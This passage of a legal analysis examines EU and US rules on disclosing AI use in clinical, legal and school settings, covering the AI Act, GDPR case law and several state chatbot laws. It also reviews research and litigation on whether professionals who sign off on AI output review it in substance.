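The omnibus also moved the cut-off date for an exemption that could matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the rules start, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A private school could buy a marking program in November 2027 and never have to give its students a decision notice about it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, which should cover many state schools and public hospitals. Vendors often replace the model underneath an AI tool, and that may well count as a significant change, but the omnibus does not settle the point.

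The start date for Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is uncertain. The omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not start until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover everything in use today. A request made now under Article 86 will probably fail.

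### Whether data protection law adds a duty

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the AI Act's timetable does not affect it. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which is usually the clinic, law firm or school.

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a controller must tell people what it uses their data for and who receives the data, even if they don't ask. A clinic that passes patients' messages to an AI company must therefore name that company, or at least the type of company, in its privacy notice. Article 15 lets people request similar information and a copy of their data, normally within a month. A patient who reads these disclosures carefully could learn that an AI company handles her messages, but probably not that its software drafted a particular reply she received.

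The controller has further duties when it makes a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human step in, give her view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Under Articles 13 to 15, the controller must also tell the person that it makes such decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

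A decision can still count as "solely" automated if a controller employs someone merely to approve every result, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, finding that the company had dismissed drivers by automated decision because its staff's part in the process was little more than symbolic.

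The Court of Justice widened Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for the applicant's likelihood of repaying. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the applicant would have to ask the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated.

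The ruling might extend to a doctor or teacher who relies heavily on a score. But it concerned a separate company whose low scores almost always led to refusal. That situation differs from one in which a professional weighs a score against what she knows about the person.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) addresses what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Providing an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a controller might show how far different data would have changed the result. If the controller objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must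 submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest in the explanation against the controller's interest in secrecy.

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited effect because it overlaps with this GDPR right. That is plausible for fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. Article 86 should add more where a human decides with an AI's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR mostly doesn't cover those decisions.

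In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could more easily justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act, and many countries were slow to set them up. In summer 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five countries that had fully notified the European Commission of their contact points: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or its corporate group developed. It would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually supervise a patient assistant that a vendor builds on another company's model.

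Formal enforcement of the transparency rules began on 2 August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, a concession the omnibus extended to somewhat larger firms. The same maximum applies to breaches of Article 26(11). The Act sets no specific fine for breaches of Article 86, so member states mostly decide the penalty. They also decide how far to fine public bodies such as state schools.

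National data protection authorities can impose higher fines under the GDPR, up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. People can also sue for compensation under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, they can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation.

### The patient, the tenant and the student

If the 71-year-old patient lives in the EU and asks a portal assistant about her dizziness, Article 50(1) requires the assistant's provider to inform her that she is talking to an AI. The European Commission lists health advice among the settings likely to need reminders during the chat.

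If a doctor checks an AI-drafted reply before sending it to a patient, Article 50(1) of the AI Act does not apply. If the doctor sends it unread, the patient can argue that it does, but only against the tool's vendor. Drafting replies is not an Annex III use. A tool that works out medication advice from her record may be a medical device, and so high-risk from August 2028, but that won't entitle her to a notice. Advice to stand up slowly is hardly a decision about her under Article 22 of the GDPR. At most, she can expect a line in the clinic's privacy notice.

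She has a better claim if software ranked her message as routine and a nurse didn't see it until three days later. She gets no identity notice, because the ranking program doesn't converse with her. But a program that searches patients' messages for emergencies might count as emergency triage under Annex III, in which case the clinic would owe her a decision notice from December 2027. This is uncertain because Annex III's wording fits an emergency department more naturally than an inbox.

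The GDPR might help her sooner. For three days, the software's ranking was the only decision made about her message, and it relied on health data. A three-day delay could significantly affect a woman who fell last winter. If it did, the clinic needed her explicit consent or a specific law allowing it before letting software rank messages alone, and had to tell her that software was doing so.

EU law gives the tenant the least protection. His lawyer sent the letter, so it is mediated use. Annex III of the AI Act would cover an AI that a judge or arbitrator used to apply the law to his dispute, but not one that his lawyer used to advise him. Article 22 of the GDPR does not help either, because the lawyer only gave advice and the tenant will decide whether to accept half his deposit. In *SCHUFA*, a lender relied on a score that described someone else.

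The tenant may do better under consumer law. According to the European Commission, EU law prohibits misleading omissions about a service's main characteristics, and AI may be one of them when the service is AI-driven, as with subscription chatbots and virtual coaching. A firm that sells AI-generated advice as a lawyer's is a less obvious case, but the same reasoning seems to apply, and it resembles the argument from fair dealing.

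The student has the strongest claim, though much of it has yet to take effect. A program that marks essays evaluates learning outcomes, and it may also help determine what education the student can access, since a mark of 60 would have qualified the student for the advanced course. From December 2027 the school will have to give the student a decision notice even if the teacher reconsidered the mark, unless the program is old enough to be exempt. If the school based the 58 on the program's output, the student should also be able to request an explanation under Article 86.

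Until then, the student has to rely on the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so the student can probably request a copy of what the school holds about the essay. Whether the school must also explain the mark depends on what the teacher did. If she entered the program's 58 without considering it, the mark probably came from automated processing alone, and losing a place on the course may well be a significant effect. The school might then have to show what would have raised the mark to 60. It would also need either a law permitting it to mark essays this way or the student's explicit consent.

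If the teacher read the essay and agreed with the program's mark of 58, Article 22 does not apply, and the GDPR does not require the school to explain how the program reached the mark. The student can't tell from the mark whether the teacher read the essay and agreed with it, but can ask the school whether it made an automated decision, and Article 15 requires the school to answer.

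## What US bot disclosure laws require

No general federal statute requires US businesses to tell people they are talking to an AI. Several states have passed their own laws, which differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. One state requires disclosure only if the business intends to deceive. Others require it when a reasonable person could be misled, when the person asks, or when a conversation begins.

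Most US bot disclosure laws require only a notice that the person is communicating with an AI, so they apply when the AI communicates with the person directly. They don't cover a doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply about dizziness or a lawyer who pastes a model's advice into a letter. The laws also differ in what triggers the notice.

Suppose a law firm's website has a chat window run by a language model called "Anna", and the firm doesn't mention anywhere that Anna is a language model. A tenant opens the chat. Anna asks about his lease, his deposit and the landlord's offer, tells him he seems to have a good claim, and offers him a paid consultation.

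### Intent to deceive

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, was the first state law on bots, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). The law applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

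These conditions exclude most professional advice. A portal assistant that answers a question about a blood-pressure drug is not selling anything. A program that marks essays doesn't converse with students, and the school isn't trying to sell them anything. Schwartz (2019), writing for California business lawyers, noted that public-service bots may meet the definition of a bot but be largely unaffected, because they don't try to influence commercial or electoral decisions.

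SB 1001 comes closer to covering Anna, since the firm wants the tenant to pay for a consultation. But someone would have to prove that the firm meant to mislead him both about Anna being a bot and about what it told him. If the firm never thought about a notice, or didn't intend Anna's account of his claim to mislead him, the law probably doesn't apply.

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. Public prosecutors would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. People who have lost money can sue under the same law, but mainly to recover it. AB 410, a bill to amend SB 1001, stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

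### What a reasonable person would believe

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a business to give notice when its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, whether or not the business intends to deceive. The law applies to anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce with consumers, regardless of the size of the business, and has no special exception for professionals.

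Anna's human name and fluent replies could easily mislead a reasonable tenant into thinking Anna is a person. If the firm headed the chat window "automated assistant", a reasonable tenant probably would not be misled, and the firm might owe no further notice. Verrill (2025), a law firm with offices in Maine, expects many companies to disclose in every case rather than judge whether a chatbot would mislead people.

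Maine's law may reach slightly beyond chatbots because it also refers to other computer technology. It could apply if a firm let software answer clients' emails under a lawyer's name with nobody reading the answers, since clients could well believe they were dealing with the lawyer. That argument fails if the lawyer reads and sends each email herself, even if a model wrote every word.

Violating Maine's chatbot law also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The attorney general can sue, and CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* (2025) puts the penalty at up to $1,000. Consumers can also sue under the Act if the deception cost them money or property. While the bill was pending, a witness told the Maine Legislature that undisclosed bots are more dangerous where people expect a licensed professional, such as a medical expert or financial adviser, but the law applies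 the same rules to clinics as to shops.

California adopted a similar test for large companies on 28 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). The law bars private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires them to give notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

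AB 1609 also requires companies to let customers ask for a human during business hours through an ordinary command or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. It should try to keep later waits under 15 minutes each and the total under an hour. The company doesn't have to connect or respond to requests made by email, web form or voicemail within 15 minutes.

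AB 1609 will do less for people seeking professional advice than its headline suggests. The human they can reach handles the sale and delivery of goods and services, and doesn't have to be a lawyer, a nurse or anyone else qualified to reconsider what the chatbot said. Hospitals are exempt for almost everything they discuss with patients, including scheduling and billing. Few firms that represent tenants earn the $500 million a year needed for the law to cover them. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

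### A direct question or a high-risk conversation

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the chapter of the state code that now contains Utah's disclosure rules, requires disclosure in two situations. The first arises when a supplier uses generative AI to deal with someone in a consumer transaction. The supplier must disclose the AI only if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human. "Are you a real person?" would count, but "Can I speak to someone about this?" probably would not.

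Under the second trigger, people who work in a regulated occupation must disclose, without being asked, that a client is interacting with generative AI if the interaction is high-risk. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive data, such as health or financial data, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The chapter lists medical, legal, financial and mental health advice as examples. The professional must give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken conversation, or in writing before a written one begins.

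Utah's original 2024 act required this notice whenever a regulated professional's client interacted with generative AI. The 2025 amendments limited it to high-risk interactions, according to the National Law Review. In 2026 the legislature amended the chapter's definitions and liability section but did not change either disclosure duty.

Utah defines a regulated occupation as one that its Department of Commerce regulates and that requires a state licence or certification. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists qualify. Lawyers and teachers appear not to, because the Utah Supreme Court oversees lawyers and the state's education board licenses teachers. So a lawyer whose bot gives legal advice seems to owe no notice until the client asks, even though legal advice is on the list of high-risk subjects.

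Utah law gives the 71-year-old patient more protection than the tenant. If her clinic's portal assistant answers her question about dizziness, it is giving medical advice and probably handling health data, so a clinician who provides care through it must make sure she gets a notice first. In the EU, that duty would fall on the assistant's vendor. But if her doctor sends an AI-drafted reply, she is interacting with the doctor, and Utah's rule doesn't apply. The chapter also defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation with a consumer "with limited or no human oversight", which hardly fits a drafting tool.

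Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation or go to court. A violation also counts as a deceptive practice under the state's consumer sales law, so a client who lost money may be able to sue. A business is safe from enforcement of the disclosure duties if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction, which encourages early notice even though the law's first trigger doesn't require it.

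### Notice at the start and at intervals

New York's law on companion chatbots, which maintain something like a personal relationship with the user, has been in force since November 2025. It requires operators to give a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The duty applies whether or not anyone was misled, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

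California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. For adults, it again uses the reasonable-person test. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and every three hours it must repeat the reminder and suggest a break, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). Most bot laws offer a weaker remedy. In 2026 California added SB 1119, which among other things prohibits companion chatbots from claiming to be human when talking to children, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

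Neither state's companion law covers a bot that a business uses only for customer service, so nearly all clinics' and law firms' assistants are exempt. A general chatbot might qualify if a user confides in it for months. That user may well also ask it about drugs or deposits, but the law would require a notice because of the relationship, not the advice.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require operators of conversational AI open to the public to tell users that the service is AI, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The act also imposes extra duties for minors and bars operators from presenting output as a licensed professional's service. BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) mentions numerous exceptions, including one for commerce-related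 assistance. A law firm would probably argue that this exception covers its intake bot.

### The triggers applied to the intake bot

The table assumes that each state's law applies to the firm and that the tenant has not asked what Anna is.

| Law | Trigger | Does the firm owe the tenant a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Intent to deceive, to make a sale or win a vote | Only if it meant to mislead him about Anna and about what Anna told him |
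| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Yes, most likely |
| California AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Only if the firm's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Utah, consumer transactions | A clear question | Not until he asks |
| Utah, regulated occupations | A high-risk interaction | Probably not, because the Department of Commerce doesn't regulate lawyers |
| New York companion law | Start of the interaction, then every three hours | No, Anna is a customer service bot |
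| California SB 243 | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | No, for the same reason |
| Colorado's chatbot act | Use of a public conversational AI | Probably not, if the exception for commerce covers intake |

Maine's trigger is the only one likely to help a tenant who doesn't suspect he is talking to a bot and is dealing with an ordinary firm. The simplest way for a firm with clients in several states to satisfy every rule in the table is to have the bot identify itself before the first question and keep a label on the screen. The tenant still wouldn't know whether a lawyer will read what he typed.

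### Colorado's decision notices

Colorado is the main state to require a decision notice across many fields. Its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, though a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

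The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an automated system's output will "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone. The law applies even if a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Unlike the 2024 act, it does not cover legal services.

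Before using the system, a deployer must tell people that it will use it and how they can learn more, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the EU, people get an explanation under Article 86 only if they ask for one.

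If a grading program's score of 58 kept the student out of the advanced course, the school may have denied access to an "education opportunity", a phrase the law leaves undefined. If so, the school would have to describe the program's role, but could do so through the channels it already uses for student records. If the teacher marked the essay herself and then found that the program's mark agreed with hers, the program probably didn't affect the outcome, and the school wouldn't have to give notice.

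The law does little for patients because it exempts healthcare providers that operate in Colorado and are covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all of its requirements. These providers must still give patients a "general notice of use of advanced technologies", which they can include in other paperwork about patients' rights. That notice would not tell the 71-year-old that software had ranked her message as routine. Even without this exemption, she would have trouble relying on the law, because it also excludes administrative routing and customer service triage.

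Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which the state can seek up to $20,000, but until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to correct the violation first. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reported in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office planned to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but objected that this promise is not binding. Clients might object too, because a school that neglected to post a notice would face little risk of enforcement at first.

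California's own rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy act, also start on 1 January. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. California's rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data. They apply when software substantially replaces human decision-making, with an exemption if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The business must give notice before or when it collects the data, and the notice must explain what part a human plays. Colorado has no such exemption, so its duty applies even when a person reviews the output, as long as the output affected the outcome.

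### How general deception law fills the gaps

Laws against deception can apply where no bot law does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws that let them sue.

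The FTC used this power against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not employed lawyers to check the output. The final order, from early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

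DoNotPay's customers knew they were dealing with a robot because the company marketed its service that way. The alleged deception was about how well the robot worked. An identity notice therefore doesn't protect a business that exaggerates what its AI can do. A law firm that called Anna "as reliable as our partners" would risk a deception claim even if the chat window were labeled "AI".

The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, also from September 2024, involved mediated use. The Dallas company sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals had given Pieces patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the tool seriously made things up) of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty,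 but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures and to warn them of known harmful uses.

Those customers are the hospitals. The settlement doesn't require anyone to tell patients that the tool exists, but it may help patients indirectly by giving their doctors better evidence of the tool's reliability.

Neither case involved a professional who hid AI use from a client. That could be considered deception because a lawyer's signature under a letter implies that she formed the opinion in it. If she pasted in a model's answer unread, the implication is false, and many clients would have acted differently had they known. This reasoning seems sound, but state consumer laws often give professionals special protection. Texas, for example, generally exempts claims for damages over professional services that are essentially advice, judgment or opinion. It makes exceptions for express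 misrepresentations of fact, and for withholding information to win a client who would otherwise have refused. A tenant who asked before signing up whether a lawyer would read his papers, and was falsely told yes, would have a much better case than one who never asked.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but its best-known attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers onerous. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act in particular. It also called for federal legislation to replace state rules, except child-safety laws. That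 exception would probably preserve the reminders that companion chatbots must give minors.

Cancelling a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. States have kept passing laws since the order. Newsom signed AB 1609 nine months after it, and on 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still listed the Colorado and California decision rules as due to start on 1 January. For now, businesses should treat the state duties as binding, though Colorado's are the least certain because of the xAI lawsuit.

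If Congress or a court overrode only the laws written for AI, the tenant might still have some protection. The general ban on deception would remain because it applies equally to people, such as a receptionist who pretends to be a lawyer.

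## Whether a human really reviewed the AI's output

A review exemption assumes that a qualified person reconsidered what the AI produced. California's AB 3030, for example, waives the required notice on AI-written clinical messages if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them. If the provider only clicked "send", the patient gets neither the notice nor the review. She is worse off than a patient whose clinic discloses that software wrote the reply, because she has no reason to double-check the message.

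### What a real review includes

The European guidelines and California's rules on automated decisions call for a competent reviewer who has the relevant facts and the power to change the result, but they set no minimum review time. To protect the client, a standard also needs to require enough time for the review and a record of when the reviewer disagreed with the AI.

To judge a draft reply about dizziness, the doctor needs the facts it should have taken into account, including the patient's fall and her second blood-pressure drug. If the screen shows only the question and the draft, the doctor can check that the reply is true in general but not that it suits this patient. The doctor also needs time to look for omissions, which are slow to find because nothing on the screen points to them.

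A reviewer's competence depends on the question. A medical assistant can correct the clinic's opening hours but probably can't judge whether two drugs together make a fall likely. A lawyer who has never handled a deposit claim can't do much to check a model's estimate of the tenant's chances.

The reviewer must also be free to reject the output. Even if policy allows a nurse to do so, she isn't really free to if her manager counts every departure from the software against her. The clinic should keep the AI's original draft beside the message it sent, with a short reason for any change to the advice. If a doctor has handled a thousand drafts and never changed the advice, the clinic should find out why.

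### Experiments with planted errors

In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy and 75 percent called them safe to use.

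The study had only twenty doctors, and they worked in a simulated inbox, so they had no memory of the patients. The woman's own doctor might remember her fall. Because every doctor worked from drafts, the study can't separate errors missed through ordinary lapses from those missed through automation bias, which is undue deference to a machine's suggestion.

A randomised trial in Pakistan comes closer to separating the two. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9 percent. The other half scored 73.3 percent after the researchers planted errors in three of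 the six recommendations. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The fall on the three altered cases was probably steeper than the average, which also includes three cases with sound advice. But the comparison group had good advice throughout, so part of the gap may come from losing help rather than from being misled. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

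Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
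|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protects against automation bias. The odds of such bias were about 90 percent lower at the higher level of training, though the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

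The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Doctors reviewing AI drafts in their inboxes face the same problem, because approving a draft takes one click, while fixing it may mean opening the record, checking a drug and rewriting a paragraph.

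### When reviewers catch the errors

Some studies find little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible for online workers, but it doesn't explain Biro's result, since those physicians were doing a familiar part of their job.

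The best evidence that review can work comes from law. Los Angeles courts receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the creditor wins because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that gives a recommendation on whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on in the original filing.

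They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, half the students with the assistant and half without. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and spent about a quarter less time on each. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right, but the good recommendations they accepted outweighed these errors.

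Several features made this review easier than a doctor's. The students had a fixed checklist and had to record a decision on every item. They could verify an answer, such as the date of a last payment, faster than they could have found it. They also had up to ten minutes a case, so Worledge and colleagues haven't shown that the method works in the four minutes that court staff get.

A clinic could borrow part of the design by having each draft quote the lines of the record the AI used. This would expose a misread dose but not the missing fall, because the draft would leave out any line the AI ignored. The court assistant avoids this problem only because the law lists what every file must contain. A clinic could write a similar list for medication questions that includes recent falls and other drugs.

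Doctors who see the patient themselves may also defer less to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and there was no significant difference between the groups in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though similar averages could hide individual cases in which a doctor followed bad advice.

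Research on marking has mostly measured how well AI marks agree with human ones, not whether a teacher who sees the program's 58 would correct it. But it helps show where a teacher should focus. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals on handwritten university exams, but the AI's totals averaged 0.68 marks higher. That difference could move a student across a grade boundary, so for students near one, the study recommends using AI to assist human marking, not replace it. The student with 58 is near a boundary, two marks short of the advanced course.

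A teacher can save time by having several models mark the same work and reviewing only the items on which they disagree. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that this works well for structured questions with a single right answer. For work that markers judge as a whole, it was little better than picking scripts at random, and the study concludes that humans must mark everything or moderate the marks afterwards. Essays seem to need the same treatment.

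### How often professionals send drafts unedited

In live pilots, clinicians sent few AI drafts untouched. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises one pilot in which staff used 17.5 percent of drafts at first and 35.8 percent later. Only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with minimal or no edits. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure appears to be a share of all drafts. If so, between about one in fourteen and one in seven of the drafts staff used went out with minimal or no edits.

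*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58 percent of cases, but in most of those they discarded nearly all of its words. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, they typically changed about 18 percent of the words.

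The Dutch timings suggest that the clinicians read the drafts. Those who kept a good part of the draft waited 53 seconds before starting to write, while those who started with a blank reply waited 34 seconds. The first group then spent 14 seconds less on writing, so total time was about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. But the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, so these drafts contained less that could harm anyone than a reply about a blood-pressure drug would.

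In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used ambient AI to draft their notes. Of 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 14.9 percent unedited. The researchers separately assessed 356 drafts and found that 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as stating that a patient has diabetes when she doesn't.

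All these pilots used models from 2023 or 2024, and the Davis physicians were volunteers. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably send more of them unedited. That may be reasonable for any single draft, but it gives reviewers less practice at finding the errors that remain.

### Sign-off without judgment: Cigna and UnitedHealth

A professional's signature on a decision doesn't prove that they reviewed it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program called PxDx flagged claims for procedures that weren't on a list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor could then reject the claims in batches without opening a patient's file.

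Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Even if that is true, a doctor cannot weigh a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. To defend the reviews, Cigna would have to argue that these claims needed no medical judgment, which would mean the doctor's signature added nothing.

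The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* are trying to enforce a promise that humans would decide coverage. The suit began in November 2023 in a federal court in Minnesota. It alleges that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation, and pressed employees to stop paying after the predicted date, Healthcare Dive reported. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

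The judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The company's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did. A doctor's name under a reply similarly implies that the doctor reviewed it.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end, and what its AI review board did. Much of this evidence bears on whether reviewers had the authority to disagree with the prediction, since a medical director whose pay depends on following it is not free to reject it.

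The order also cites Senate investigators' finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind it. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but physicians applying stricter criteria could also have caused the increase.

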